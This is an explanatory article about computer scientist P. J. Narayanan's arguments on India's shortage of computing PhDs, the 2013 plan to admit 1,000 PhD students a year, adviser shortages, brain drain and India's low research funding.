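# P. J. Narayanan on India's computing PhDs, research funding and links between universities and industry

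## Who Narayanan is and how he first described the problem

P. J. Narayanan is an Indian computer scientist who works on computer vision, which involves extracting information from images, and on parallel computing, in which many processors share one task. He directed the International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad), a non-profit research university, from April 2013 to August 2025. From 2012 to 2014 he was also president of ACM India, the Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing researchers and professionals. Since about 2011 he has argued publicly that India trains too few good computing researchers, spends too little on research, and wrongly treats a few excellent groups as evidence of general strength.

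### Career and public record

Narayanan earned his first degree in 1984 at Kharagpur, one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), India's best-known government-funded engineering universities. After two years at CMC, a state-owned computer company, he left for the United States. He completed his doctorate under Larry Davis at the University of Maryland in 1992, then spent four years on the research faculty of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The national engineering academy, INAE, lists among his main contributions "Virtualised Reality", a method of filming an event with many cameras and rebuilding it in three dimensions, and his later work on general computing with graphics chips.

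Narayanan returned to India in 1996 to lead computer vision and virtual reality at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), a defence laboratory in Bangalore. He had worked for a state company, an American university and a government laboratory before he joined an Indian university. According to the career summary on his web page, he joined IIIT Hyderabad as an associate professor in 2000, became a professor in 2004 and served as dean of research from 2006 until he became director. Sandeep Shukla, a cyber-security researcher from IIT Kanpur, succeeded him as director on 20 August 2025, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *New Director Handover*.

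His opinions on research policy appear in a small and rather mixed record. The earliest item is a one-page letter with two signatories. A longer report from 2013 came out of a meeting of 50 university teachers and 18 industry researchers, so readers can't safely attribute any particular sentence in it to him. The rest is mostly panel remarks and short interviews. The interviewers tended to ask about his institute, and as its director he had an obvious reason to answer positively. EducationWorld's *P.J. Narayanan*, for example, opens with a question about IIIT Hyderabad's goals for 2047.

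In 2019, Narayanan and two colleagues introduced a set of articles about the region in Communications of the ACM. Their introduction, *Welcome to the India Region Special Section*, praised the region's highly trained workforce and top universities and did not mention a shortage of PhDs. One would expect that of a welcome note, so the omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

### Where India trains computing researchers

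A PhD student spends several years on an unsolved research problem, publishes the results and defends a thesis. The adviser, normally a university teacher with a doctorate, helps choose the problem, criticises the drafts and judges when the work is good enough. One person can do this properly for only a few students at a time, and Indian universities limit admissions accordingly. The PhD ordinance of DNLU (2022), a law university that follows the national regulations, bases the number of places on the number of teachers eligible to supervise and gives students between three and six years to finish.

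Few institutions can offer such supervision in computing. The Ministry of Education's official survey of higher education, *AISHE 2021-22*, counted 1,168 universities and 45,473 colleges across all subjects. A decade earlier, Pankaj Jalote, then director of IIIT Delhi, drew up a list of 39 computing departments able to produce PhDs of decent quality, with the help of a review board of department heads and industrial research directors (Jalote 2012, *ACM Survey on PhD Production in India in Computer Science*).

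Several kinds of institution appear on that list. The central government funds the IITs and also the National Institutes of Technology (NITs), a second and less selective group of engineering universities. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research (TIFR) in Mumbai exist chiefly for research. The institutes that share the initials IIIT specialise in information technology and differ in who founded and runs them; IIIT Hyderabad began in 1998 as a public-private partnership, with land and buildings from the state government. Older general universities and a few private institutes make up the remainder. The departments varied a good deal in size, as these examples from Jalote's returns for 2011–12 show:

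| Department | Kind of institution | Teachers with a PhD | PhD students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Institute of Science | Research university | 40 | 103 |
| IIT Bombay | IIT | 39 | 94 |
| IIIT Hyderabad | Public-private partnership | 39 | 47 |
| Jadavpur University | General university | 22 | 35 |
| TIFR | Research institute | 10 | 23 |
| NIT Warangal | NIT | 9 | 11 |

Universities and companies recruit from the same small pool of graduates. Jalote had job data for 68 people who finished in 2011–12. Their most common job was teaching in India, followed by a temporary research post abroad. According to ACM India's *Report on the Faculty Summit on Research and Innovation* (2013), participants in that year's meeting concluded that companies wanted people with research training for their product groups as well as their laboratories. The newspaper DNA quoted Microsoft's head in India complaining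 that the shortage left colleges without enough qualified teachers and firms without the people they needed for advanced work.

Universities and companies compete for PhD graduates. A graduate who joins a company is usually no longer available to advise the next PhD students, and one who settles abroad is lost to both universities and companies at home, a loss known as brain drain. A country with few advisers produces few PhDs, and so gets few new advisers.

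### The letter of June 2011

ACM was new to India as a formal organisation when Narayanan first wrote about this problem. It set up an India Council around 2009, and teaching was one of its concerns from the start. Mathai Joseph, a council member and adviser to the software company Tata Consultancy Services, complained in *ACM and India* (Communications of the ACM) that Indian industry trained people on particular products and neglected the long term. He added that many Indians doubted there was any science in computing.

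Narayanan co-chaired the council with Anand Deshpande of the software company Persistent Systems. In June 2011 the two signed a letter from the council, *Computing and India*, in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM. The letter therefore gives the joint opinions of a university researcher and a businessman, writing on behalf of a society that wanted members and partners in India.

Narayanan and Deshpande began with the history of computing in India. TIFR and the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata started building their own computers in the early 1950s, and in the 1960s commercial computer centres took on work such as electricity billing and airline scheduling. India fell behind towards the end of the 1970s, as manufacturers elsewhere moved to chips that packed very large numbers of circuits together, which took advanced technology and billions in investment. Foreign software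 moved ahead as well. Narayanan and Deshpande blamed "inadequate research activities" in universities and industry.

Recovery came instead from worldwide demand for programmers as organisations computerised in the 1980s. India had many young people who knew English and badly needed jobs. The Year 2000 problem brought a surge of work, because programs around the world that stored years as two digits had to be fixed. Better software tools let people without first-rate training do the work, and fast data lines let them do it from India. By 2011, according to the letter, an industry that had barely existed in the early 1990s directly employed over three million people and contributed nearly 7% of GDP. The two co-chairs wrote that during the boom the country had "clearly missed investing in high-quality academics and research".

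The second half of this history is better supported than the first. Lack of research is at best a partial explanation for the lag of the 1970s, and the letter leaves out government policy. William Aspray gives policy the central role in *The Role of Policy in the Rise of the Indian Software … Industry*. A 1951 law required firms to get a licence before they made a new product. A 1973 law capped foreign companies' stakes in Indian firms at 40%, and IBM left in 1978 after failing to win an exemption. Until 1984 importers paid 135% duty on computer hardware. Policymakers also feared that automation would destroy jobs, so nobody in government made a serious effort to computerise the country or build a hardware industry. Rajaraman's *History of Computing in India* (2015) also treats politics and government policy as the two forces that shaped the field.

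TIFR's own computer is also a difficult case for the letter, because the research succeeded but a shortage of foreign currency stopped India from building on it. TIFR's engineers completed the TIFRAC, India's first working computer, in 1960, on a fraction of a Western budget, and it matched the speed of IBM's machines. But IBM had released the programming language Fortran in 1957, which needed four times the memory that the TIFRAC had. After a foreign exchange crisis in 1958, India could not afford to import more. Dwai Banerjee, a scholar of science and technology at MIT who tells this story in a 2026 book, calls it "very much an external constraint story" in the MIT article *The tech revolution that wasn't*.

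Banerjee also reverses part of the letter's causal order. He argues that from the late 1970s a new group won support for software services by promising quick profits, while manufacturing and research would have taken a decade or more. If he is right, weak research was partly a result of the path India took. It was probably both a cause and a result. Laboratories that cannot import machines do less research, and an industry that earns well without research has little reason to pay for it. The letter gives no evidence to separate these explanations, but its case for investing in research does not really depend on which is right.

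### Three million professionals and a hundred PhDs

In the letter's central comparison, Narayanan and Deshpande found it "puzzling" that a country with more than three million IT professionals and over a million undergraduates in computing produced "barely 100 quality Ph.D.s each year". They did not define "quality" or cite a source for any of the three numbers. Joseph had put the number of computing professionals at between 1.5 and 2 million not long before, so the three million figure is uncertain. The imbalance is huge on either count, with one new PhD a year for every 30,000 professionals on the letter's figure, or for every 15,000 on Joseph's lowest.

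This may not be so puzzling, because a services industry can employ millions and need very few researchers. Aspray describes the Indian firms of 1980 as, in effect, recruiters that sent programmers to work at customers' sites under the customers' direction. By 1990 custom software made up 80% of the work. This business needs many trained graduates, and the companies trained them. By the time Jalote and Natarajan (2019) described the industry in Communications of the ACM, Indian IT services firms were spending over $1.6 billion a year on training. The letter's own remark that modern tools had empowered people without top-class training also explains a good part of the puzzle.

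The services boom may also have reduced the supply of PhD students. Participants in the 2013 meeting thought that students were least motivated to take doctorates in computing and engineering, because industry offered attractive alternatives.

Demand from industry has grown since then. Jalote and Natarajan counted over 400,000 engineers in the Indian research and development centres of global companies. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, almost all major software companies in India have separate teams for long-term research problems. Neither article's claim establishes how many jobs require a PhD, and many engineers in development centres do ordinary product work. Still, the argument that Indian industry has no use for researchers is weaker now than it was in 1990.

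The comparison with undergraduates is much the stronger one, because students need teachers however much the software industry sells. If one teacher serves twenty students, a million undergraduates need 50,000 teachers. At 100 PhDs a year, producing that many would take 500 years, even if every graduate chose to teach. Narayanan and Deshpande called it "practically impossible" to create enough PhDs for the colleges and suggested a master's course instead. The number of students has grown since then. NDTV reported official figures that put enrolment in engineering and technology at 4.63 million across all levels, with computer engineering the largest branch.

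### Research groups across borders

In research, the two co-chairs wanted more doctoral students and more people to advise them. They hoped to achieve this through "networked" research groups, with members at institutions in India and abroad. They invited computing researchers around the world to set up such groups and joint doctoral programmes with Indian institutions, noting that teams spread over several countries were already normal in industry. ACM would help by starting collaborations and bringing its leading conferences to India.

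The proposal does fit the bottleneck, because new advisers take years to train, whereas a professor abroad can start co-supervising a student in India at once. Narayanan and Deshpande also wrote in the letter that computer science "has many Indians, but only a small fraction work in India". A joint group could draw on some of those people without asking them to move back, although Narayanan and Deshpande did not make that connection.

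The analogy with industry is weaker. A multinational company pays everyone on the team and owns what they produce, whereas two universities have to agree on who admits the student, who awards the degree, who pays and who gets the credit. The letter includes no budget, target or answers to these questions. At the 2013 meeting, two years later, participants were still recommending multinational collaboration. They warned that institutions might have to change their models to allow for it, and complained that Indian funding rules supported travel abroad "with great reluctance, if at all". ACM's list of its current activities in India includes partial travel grants for researchers presenting papers at major international conferences. These grants are useful but provide much less than a joint research group would.

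IIT Bombay and Monash University in Australia already ran a doctoral programme of the kind they had in mind, a joint research academy that Jalote included among his 39 entries. In 2012 the academy had 20 PhD students in computing and no faculty of its own, and it awarded no computing doctorates. Its students depended on advisers from the two universities, and at IIT Bombay 39 teachers with doctorates already had 94 PhD students between them.

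## The 2013 plan to admit 1,000 computing PhD students a year

Narayanan and Deshpande gave a rough figure when they wrote that India produced "barely 100" good computing PhDs a year. Almost everyone else used rough figures too, and many put the number below 50. Jalote made a proper attempt to count in 2012. In February 2013, while Narayanan was president of ACM India, computing researchers met in New Delhi and discussed how to multiply the number. Their target was for the country's best departments to admit 1,000 PhD students a year.

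### Counting the PhDs

Jalote sent a form to the heads of the 39 departments on his list. He asked how many PhDs they had awarded between August 2011 and July 2012, how many PhD students they had and how many of their teachers held doctorates. Twenty-six replied, a few with only basic figures by email, and reported awarding 108 PhDs in that period.

Jalote had to estimate the figures for the departments that had not replied. Seven of them listed their PhD enrolment on their websites. In the departments that had replied, that year's PhD graduates equalled 12% of the PhD students enrolled, so he applied that rate to the seven and got 11 more PhDs. For the other six, he could find only the number of teachers. Elsewhere there were 1.9 PhD students for each teacher with a doctorate, so he used that ratio to guess the enrolment and then applied the 12% rate. The Indian Statistical Institute in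 Kolkata had 43 such teachers, which gave 82 students and 10 PhDs, more than half of the 18 PhDs he estimated for the six departments.

The total was 137. Jalote lowered it to about 125 because his formula had credited PhDs to institutes too new to have produced any. The guesswork has little effect on the total, since the departments themselves reported most of the PhDs. "Barely 100" was a little low, but much closer to the total than the usual figure of 50.

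Jalote also estimated that the 39 departments had 1,117 PhD students and 584 teachers with doctorates. If 90% of those students finished within five years, the departments would produce about 200 PhDs a year on average. Because enrolment had been growing, he assumed that output would rise in equal steps, from 137 to about 245 in the fifth year. He reduced this to 225, again to allow for overestimates. On that forecast, India would nearly double its output by about 2017 without any new plan, so the effect of a plan is only the output it adds beyond that.

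The departments commonly complained that they struggled to attract good students and lacked money for fellowships and conference travel. The average PhD stipend was Rs 18,418 a month, and no department that answered the question paid more than Rs 25,000.

### What the summit proposed

ACM India and Microsoft Research India in Bangalore organised the two-day Faculty Summit on Research and Innovation. Narayanan and Jalote attended. The summit's report, a collective document, is available on IIIT Hyderabad's website. It describes admitting 1,000 students a year as a "specific high goal discussed at the summit". No ministry or university had promised to fund that goal.

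The goal was for the top 30 institutions to admit a combined 1,000 computing PhD students a year within five years, with research as good as that of the world's top 30 universities. ACM India's report gives no way to measure research quality. Jalote had not recorded annual intake, but 1,117 students on a course of about five years implies roughly 220 entrants a year, so the goal required a four- or fivefold increase.

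They proposed a stipend of Rs 35,000 a month, nearly double the average, to match what a new graduate could earn at an IT services company. The government would freeze student loans during the PhD and might cancel them for graduates who became university teachers. PhD students could earn extra by teaching at nearby colleges, and campuses would provide housing for married students.

The participants also wanted every institution to announce that a bachelor's degree was enough for admission to a computing PhD, which would cost almost nothing. Most universities around the world admit PhD students in computing straight after a bachelor's degree, and many Indian institutions already did. But Indian students widely believed that they needed a master's degree first, and the extra years put them off.

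They also proposed PhD fellowships that students could take to any recognised institution. The top 1% of candidates in GATE, the national examination for postgraduate engineering courses, might each receive five years of funding. India already had similar fellowships in the sciences, and the participants credited them with raising enrolment there. The fellowships could also help a little-known department with one good research group compete with the IITs for strong students.

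Conference travel mattered because computing researchers value the leading conferences above many journals. Each student was to attend at least two major international conferences during the PhD, and each adviser one a year. Because other branches of engineering had somewhat different needs, the participants suggested a separate fund for computing, run through the ministry responsible for information technology. They also made several proposals for companies, including joint supervision.

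The report contains no total cost, but its figures allow a rough estimate. An intake of 1,000 a year means about 5,000 students at any time, and 5,000 stipends of Rs 35,000 a month come to Rs 210 crore a year (a crore is ten million). Paying the roughly 1,400 extra teachers the plan required the starting salary used in the report, Rs 65,000 a month, would add about Rs 110 crore a year. Housing, travel and laboratories would be additional costs.

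### Where the advisers would come from

The participants estimated that 1,000 entrants a year would require about 2,000 teachers, "at least a 4-fold increase" over the number at the 30 institutions. The table compares this with Jalote's figures for his slightly longer list.

| Case | PhD students | Teachers with a PhD | Students per teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalote's survey, 2011–12 | 1,117 | 584 | 1.9 |
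| Summit plan with 2,000 teachers | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Summit plan with no new teachers | 5,000 | 584 | 8.6 |

A load of 2.5 students per teacher was quite reasonable, since IIT Madras already had more than three. A load of 8.6 was unreasonable because the heaviest load in any department with its own teachers was five, at the National Institute of Technology in Allahabad.

The plan needed more advisers, but the existing shortage of advisers limited the number of new PhDs who could fill those posts. Jalote expected about 1,000 of the students then enrolled to graduate over the next five years, while the plan needed some 1,400 more teachers in the same period. Even if every graduate had joined one of these departments instead of going abroad or into industry, the plan would have been about 400 teachers short. The first large intake, admitted in 2018, would finish around 2023, too late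 to help.

A growing system can escape this circle, but slowly. Two hundred PhDs a year from 584 teachers is about one new PhD for every three teachers. If half of the graduates joined the same departments, the number of teachers would grow by 17% a year and pass 2,000 in about eight years. If only a quarter joined, it would take about fifteen years. Both estimates are optimistic because they ignore retirements and the years before a new teacher's first PhD student graduates.

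The participants called the hiring target "daunting". Their main answer was to recruit postdoctoral researchers from India and especially from abroad, and they thought Europe was a likely source. These researchers, who already have PhDs, would work in someone else's group for two or three years and earn nearly as much as a new assistant professor. This could have worked quickly, but a PhD takes longer than two or three years, so a permanent teacher would still have had to take responsibility for each student.

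Existing departments also had room for more students, which the fourfold figure does not account for. IIIT Hyderabad had only 1.2 PhD students per teacher in 2011–12, and IIT Kanpur had about one. If all 584 teachers had taken as many students as those at IIT Madras, enrolment would have risen to about 1,850 without any hiring. In the short run, many departments seem to have lacked good applicants more than advisers, so it made sense to start with stipends and fellowships. These measures could not have produced a fourfold increase, though they could perhaps have raised enrolment by about half.

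### Those who leave and those who return

Indians abroad were the other possible source of advisers. The 2011 letter in Communications of the ACM said that a small fraction of Indian computer scientists worked in India, but gave no figure. Jalote's job data for 68 graduates help only a little, because the survey did not track whether those in temporary research posts abroad later returned or settled there. It also could not include Indians who had gone abroad for their PhDs.

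Some of the loss happens even earlier. In *Some return, most won't*, Krithi Ramamritham, a computing researcher who returned to India after years in the United States, describes graduates who work in India for two or three years and then leave. When he checked on the students whose master's projects he had guided over ten years, almost all were working in the United States, and few had gone there for further study. These are one professor's students, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere. But they are the kind of people a PhD programme would want, and counts of PhDs don't include them.

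Ramamritham partly blames the universities. He writes that bright students who want to do a PhD in India give up on the admission process and go abroad. He wants professors to be free to find and recruit their own students. This would be much cheaper than bringing people back in mid-career.

Some researchers do return to India. In an article for The Wire, Pushkar, an Indian academic who writes on higher education, counted the assistant professors whom eight IITs had hired over the previous five or six years. In computer science, 29 of the 60 had foreign doctorates, and at Bombay and Delhi the figure was 10 out of 13. This suggests that an established IIT can attract people from abroad. But 60 hires at eight institutes over that period is fewer than two a year at each, whereas the summit's plan required about ten a year at each of 30 institutions.

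The government has tried several times to increase the flow. GIAN, a scheme from 2015, encouraged academics abroad to work with Indian institutions, and VAJRA, from 2017, brought them to India for one to three months a year. Ramamritham found such visits pleasant for both sides but thought the benefits rarely lasted. Pushkar also judges the early schemes not very successful in *Modi's latest brain regain scheme arrives at an auspicious moment* (2026). He cites a December 2025 report in which NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, blamed inflexible rules and slow procedures and recommended new fellowships for researchers abroad.

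The government opened applications for such a programme in June 2026. According to the Ministry of Education's *Prime Minister Research Chair (PMRC) Scheme* (2026), it will bring at least 120 researchers of Indian origin to Indian institutions over five years. Fellows will work there in person for up to five years, and their duties include guiding PhD students. They will receive Rs 15 lakh to Rs 60 lakh a year (a lakh is 100,000), depending on experience, plus research grants of Rs 1 crore to Rs 5 crore. Careers360 reports that total support for the most senior fellows will be around Rs 14 crore each.

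Pushkar gives this scheme a better chance than its predecessors, mainly because rich countries have tightened their immigration rules and academic careers there have become harder for Indians. But he thinks the pay compares poorly with what China and South Korea offered their own researchers abroad. For computing, the scheme's size matters more than either point. Advanced computing is one of 13 themes, and an even split would give it about nine fellows. At the summit's ratio, they could supervise two dozen PhD students. Only government institutions can host fellows, which seems to rule out IIIT Hyderabad.

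### What happened after 2013

Jalote repeated his survey for 2012–13 and tried to include every institution with a doctoral programme in computing. *ACM Survey on PhD Production in India for Computer Science* reports 194 PhDs from 48 institutions. Most of the rise from 137 came from surveying more institutions, as those in the first survey produced only about 10 more PhDs than before. The institutions in the new survey had 1,597 PhD students and 818 teachers with doctorates, again just under two students per teacher. The average stipend was Rs 18,237, about half what the summit had asked for. Departments now named a shortage of teachers as their most important problem, ahead of attracting students.

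From these figures, Jalote forecast about 350 full-time PhDs a year within five years, 260 of them from the institutions most focused on research. A single year's output is a poor guide because new students take years to complete their degrees. Between the two surveys, IIIT Hyderabad reported an increase from 39 to 60 teachers with doctorates and from 47 to 77 PhD students, but the number of PhDs it awarded fell from seven to two.

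In *ACM India's Initiatives in CS Education and Research*, a set of slides from about 2018, Madhavan Mukund of the Chennai Mathematical Institute, who had also attended the summit, wrote that PhD production was rising "but curve is flattening", but he gave no figures. He also mentioned a lack of awareness of how to approach research and suggested mentoring and summer schools, a much more modest programme than the 2013 plan.

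No later published count appears to be comparable with Jalote's, so it is impossible to say how close the top 30 institutions came to 1,000 entrants. Jalote modelled his survey on the Taulbee survey, which the Computing Research Association still runs in the United States and which covers applications, enrolment, degrees and careers. A similar survey in India would have answered this question at fairly low cost.

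PhD enrolment in all subjects rose from 117,000 in 2014–15 to 343,000 in 2023–24, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Higher Education Sector* (2026). Official totals for engineering differ. The Ministry of Education's survey for 2021–22 recorded 6,270 PhDs in engineering and technology, while NIRF (2023), the government's ranking of universities, counted 7,876 in the same year from full-time students alone at 1,239 institutions.

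Computing would reach 1,000 PhDs a year if it made up just about one in eight of the engineering PhDs that NIRF counts, and India may well have passed that number by now. But those degrees would come from hundreds of institutions. The summit wanted 1,000 students at 30 places doing world-class research, so growth in the total is weak evidence that its goal has been met.

The shortage of teachers has lasted. Shradha Kanwar, chief academic officer at Jain University, said in Times Higher Education's *'Rethink academic model' as India suffers from talent shortages* (2026) that "even the best institutions struggle to recruit", although PhD enrolment had grown by about a fifth in five years. Vacancies at the IITs have stayed high despite a major hiring campaign. News Arena India's *IIT faculty vacancies down, student-teacher ratio unclear* (2026) reports 4,596 empty posts in August 2022 and more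 than 3,500 posts filled between that September and May 2026. Yet The Wire, citing a Hindustan Times analysis, reports 4,804 vacancies at the end of January 2026, or 38% of all posts. *IITs Face Acute Faculty Shortage* (Dutta, 2026) gives the same rate at 22 of the 23 institutes that June.

The IITs can hire thousands of teachers and still have as many vacancies as before, because teachers retire and resign, and the institutes create new posts as they admit more students. In the Ministry of Education's *Filling up of Faculty Vacancies in Higher Education Institutions* (2026), a minister told parliament that central institutions had filled 17,494 teaching posts since September 2022. Two members had asked how many posts were vacant, but he did not say.

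These figures cover all subjects, and a lack of qualified people only partly explains the vacancies. At nine IITs for which The Wire gives details, nearly 60% of the vacancies were in posts reserved for historically disadvantaged castes and tribes and other groups that the state classes as backward, so the way the institutes recruit also matters. Still, 443 of the 1,501 vacancies were in the general category. ThePrint cites a parliamentary committee's finding that 38% of associate professor posts at central institutions were vacant in January 2025, compared with 18% of assistant professor posts. Universities can fill junior posts with recent PhDs, but senior advisers need years of experience in research and supervising students.

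## Research funding and the gap between the best and the average

Narayanan discussed the quality of India's PhDs and its research funding at the Dakshin Dialogues conference in Hyderabad on 5 October 2024. He was on a panel about skills and jobs with Sharath Bachegowda, a state legislator, and South First's *Misleading ‘peaks of excellence’* (2024) quotes some of his remarks. He said that Indian universities have "peaks of excellence" but that their average output is far below global standards. A few top researchers are known worldwide, he said, but the average PhD "does not perform at that level". He said policymakers look at the peaks and assume that India is only a few years from dominating certain fields. He also said that India spends only 0.6% of its GDP on research, which he called "woefully inadequate".

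He treated three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The claim that average quality is low needs a comparison of ordinary Indian researchers with ordinary researchers elsewhere. The charge against policymakers needs examples of them making the mistake. The complaint about money needs spending figures and some reason to think that more spending would raise the average, not just the best work.

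### The average and the peaks

The best researchers in every country are far better than the average ones, so such a gap in India proves little. Narayanan gave no data on the important question of whether India's average is lower than other countries'.

Publication counts offer some indirect support. India published about 207,000 science and engineering articles in 2022, more than any country except China and the United States, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *S&T Indicators Tables* (2026). But according to *Global Research Pulse India*, it ranked ninth in the Nature Index, which counts only papers in journals that a panel of researchers chose for their reputation. At least six countries with fewer papers than India rank above it in that index. A weak average Indian paper would explain this. However, the comparison is poor evidence about computing, where researchers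 present much of their best work at conferences, and it doesn't measure PhDs. A proper test would have outside examiners grade a random sample of theses from several countries.

Less evidence supports the claim about policymakers. Narayanan named nobody, and the nearest example is the government's Economic Survey of January 2026. According to ThePrint, the survey noted that India was among the top five countries in 45 of 64 critical technologies. That ranking comes from an Australian think tank that counts highly cited papers. A country of India's size can produce many of those while most of its papers are poor, so this is the kind of evidence he was warning about. But the same survey described low research spending as a continuing problem, so its writers can't have thought all was well.

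### How much India spends

Narayanan's figure of 0.6% matched the official statistics of the time. The latest estimate then available put spending on research and development (R&D) at 0.64% of GDP in 2020–21, and the Economic Survey still used it in January 2026. In July 2026 the Department of Science and Technology published new figures of 0.83% for 2021–22 and 0.84% for 2023–24. It projects 0.87% for 2024–25, the year in which he spoke, assuming that recent growth continued.

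Nearly all of the rise came between 2020–21 and 2021–22, and some of it is probably not real. Companies' reported R&D spending rose by 64.7% that year, partly because the survey covered more firms, Sunil Mani and Anurag Anand argue in *India’s R&D Boom Is Part Statistics, Part Reality* (The India Forum, 2026). Reported spending in higher education more than doubled, from Rs 11,235 crore to Rs 24,086 crore, and it is also hard to believe that universities really increased their spending that much in a year. If the earlier surveys missed firms and universities, India was already spending more than 0.64%, and the figure Narayanan used was somewhat too low.

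It makes little difference to the comparison with other countries. The table uses the department's totals for 2023 (2023–24 for India) and its figure for the business share in India. The other business shares come from the Economic Survey, as reported in Dhar (2026), *India’s R&D spend at 0.6% of GDP due to low contribution*. They correspond to slightly older totals, so the last two columns are approximate.

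| Country | R&D, % of GDP | Business share of R&D | Business R&D, % of GDP | Other R&D, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.84 | 49% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| China | 2.58 | 77% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| United States | 3.45 | 75% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| South Korea | 4.94 | 79% | 3.9 | 1.0 |

China and South Korea have since moved further ahead. China spent 2.7% of GDP on R&D in 2024, according to ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), and South Korea's share reached 5.1%, according to the OECD (2026). India's lower income does not fully explain the gap. Dhawan and Grover (2026) point out in *India's R&D inflection moment* that China already spent 1.49% in 2007, when it was about as rich as India is now.

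"Business" in the table includes state-owned companies. By ownership, the private share of Indian research spending was 52% in 2023–24, including private universities and research organisations, and the public share was 48%. Officials also quote a private share of 45%, which is about the share spent by private companies alone.

### Which spending is low

Companies account for about nine-tenths of the gap in research funding between India and China, and for more than four-fifths of the gaps with South Korea and the United States. Matching those countries' totals would depend mainly on companies spending more, which the government could encourage through tax relief, shared risk and promises to buy new products. Improving university research would require public money for universities. Narayanan's panel remarks did not distinguish between these two aims. In his 2025 interview with EducationWorld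 he asked for investment from society and "government in particular", which suggests that he mainly meant public money.

A rise in company spending on R&D might not help computing PhDs much. Information technology made up 7.9% of industrial R&D in 2023–24, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *Research & Development Statistics at a Glance 2025-26* (2026), while carmakers and other transport firms accounted for about a third and drug companies for a fifth.

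Most public research money doesn't go to universities either. Dhawan and Grover note that the defence, space and atomic energy agencies account for over 60% of spending by the central government's main scientific agencies, and spend most of it in their own laboratories. Higher education gets 12.6% of all R&D spending, though by the department's count it employs 47% of the country's researchers. That works out at roughly Rs 13 lakh a year for each university researcher, against Rs 79 lakh in private companies and Rs 1.1 crore in government laboratories. The survey may not have counted money and people at exactly the same institutions, and a computing researcher needs less equipment than a rocket engineer. Even so, a difference this large supports Narayanan's complaint better than the 0.6% he quoted.

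India's low total research spending also reflects how few researchers it has. China has about six times as many per million people, while spending per researcher in India, adjusted for prices, is nearly four-fifths of the Chinese level. So India could not triple its research spending quickly and spend the money well, because it would first have to find more researchers. The shortage of advisers that held back the 2013 plan would also limit what a larger research budget could achieve.

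### Budgets, delays and new funds

Alongside Narayanan's remarks, South First's article reported that the government had allocated Rs 1,148.25 crore for R&D in information technology, electronics and communications in 2024–25, 91% more than the year before. The 91% figure is correct only against the original 2023–24 budget of Rs 600 crore. The government added Rs 400 crore during that year, as the article mentions, and the increase over the revised total of about Rs 1,000 crore was only 15%. This budget line is less than half a percent of national R&D spending.

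Narayanan complained to EducationWorld about both the amount of research funding and the mechanisms for distributing it, which he called "confusing and riddled with elaborate processes". Other researchers agree. Sharma, Pandey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 878 researchers in the second half of 2025 for the Indian National Science Academy and NITI Aayog. In the resulting *Survey Report on Ease of Doing R&D in India*, respondents said that approvals, the release of funds, purchasing and reporting each took six to seven months on average.

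The sample consisted largely of members of the science academies and people invited to NITI Aayog's meetings, so it was not random, and only about 6% worked in mathematics or computing. The respondents had also won funding for more than half of their proposals, which makes the survey a poor guide to researchers who can't get grants. But these people know the system well, and if they wait this long, newcomers are unlikely to do better.

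Saraswat, Singh and colleagues (2026) give more detail from the same NITI Aayog exercise in *Ease of Doing Research & Development in India*. Researchers fill in similar applications on several government portals. Holders of new fellowships wait four to five months for their first payment, a serious problem for PhD students who live on it. Their proposals include a single payment system for all fellowships, with a reserve of Rs 1,000 crore to keep payments going when a ministry's money is late. They also propose giving the host institution about 20% of each grant for its running costs, up from 5% to 10% now. These reforms are cheap by the standards of research policy, and without them some of any new money would sit unspent.

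The government's main answer to such complaints is the Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), a funding body that parliament created in 2023 with a planned Rs 50,000 crore over five years. In November 2026 Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, said the government had allocated Rs 14,000 crore to it, according to Business Standard's *Pvt sector's share in R&D spending rises to 45% from 30%* (2026). He gave no figure for how much of this money researchers had received.

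The foundation's Rs 14,000 crore of public money, spread over five years, comes to Rs 2,800 crore a year. This is roughly comparable to the Rs 3,356 crore of competitive project grants that central agencies approved across all subjects in 2023–24. Not all of it is additional, because the foundation also took over the work of an older grants board. One scheme had reached individual researchers by April 2025. IIIT Hyderabad's *ANRF CEO Visit To Campus Explores Potential For Co-Funding Models* records 700 early-career grants of up to Rs 60 lakh over three years, including three to the institute's own teachers. At the maximum rate, all 700 would cost Rs 420 crore.

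A second, much larger fund, the Research, Development and Innovation Fund, dates from July 2025 and has Rs 1 lakh crore (a trillion rupees). It offers companies long, cheap loans and buys shares in start-ups. IANS's *India to lift R&D spending to 2 pc of GDP* (2026) reports that it can cover half the cost of a project, for 10 to 15 years and without collateral, in fields that include artificial intelligence. The fund addresses the bigger part of the gap with China. Karandikar said that it was not meant for universities. A university would gain from it only indirectly, for example if a company with a loan paid for research on campus.

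Sharma and Upadhyay, in *Some Measures to Boost Research in India*, accept that funds are short but doubt that money is the main obstacle. They write that many university teachers take an interest in research only until they are promoted, and that many institutions have become mills that award PhDs as decoration. They also argue that most academic funding goes to a few premier institutions, where much of the work is average, and that weaker institutions often waste or misuse what they receive.

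If they are right, more money through the existing channels would improve the best research and leave the average where it was. They propose spreading the money more widely, with a small yearly sum for every researcher who wants one. Dhawan and Grover instead want fewer, larger national programmes. Small grants seem to suit the problem Narayanan described better, since they would at least reach the average researcher. But they would be wasted on people who publish only to be promoted, so the rules that make people publish matter as much as the budget.

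### Compulsory doctorates and rankings

Narayanan criticised those rules in a March 2025 interview with the magazine Dataquest, *Good teaching is necessary for good research and vice-versa* (Pratima H, 2025). When asked about plagiarism, retracted papers and manipulated citations in Indian research, he called the situation "very sad and unfortunate" and put much of the blame on incentives. He said regulators insist on doctorates for all teachers in all kinds of institutions, so everyone wants a PhD, whatever their aspirations and whether or not anyone can guide them, and some take short cuts. He thought it should be enough for teachers in colleges that mainly teach to understand their subject and be able to teach it.

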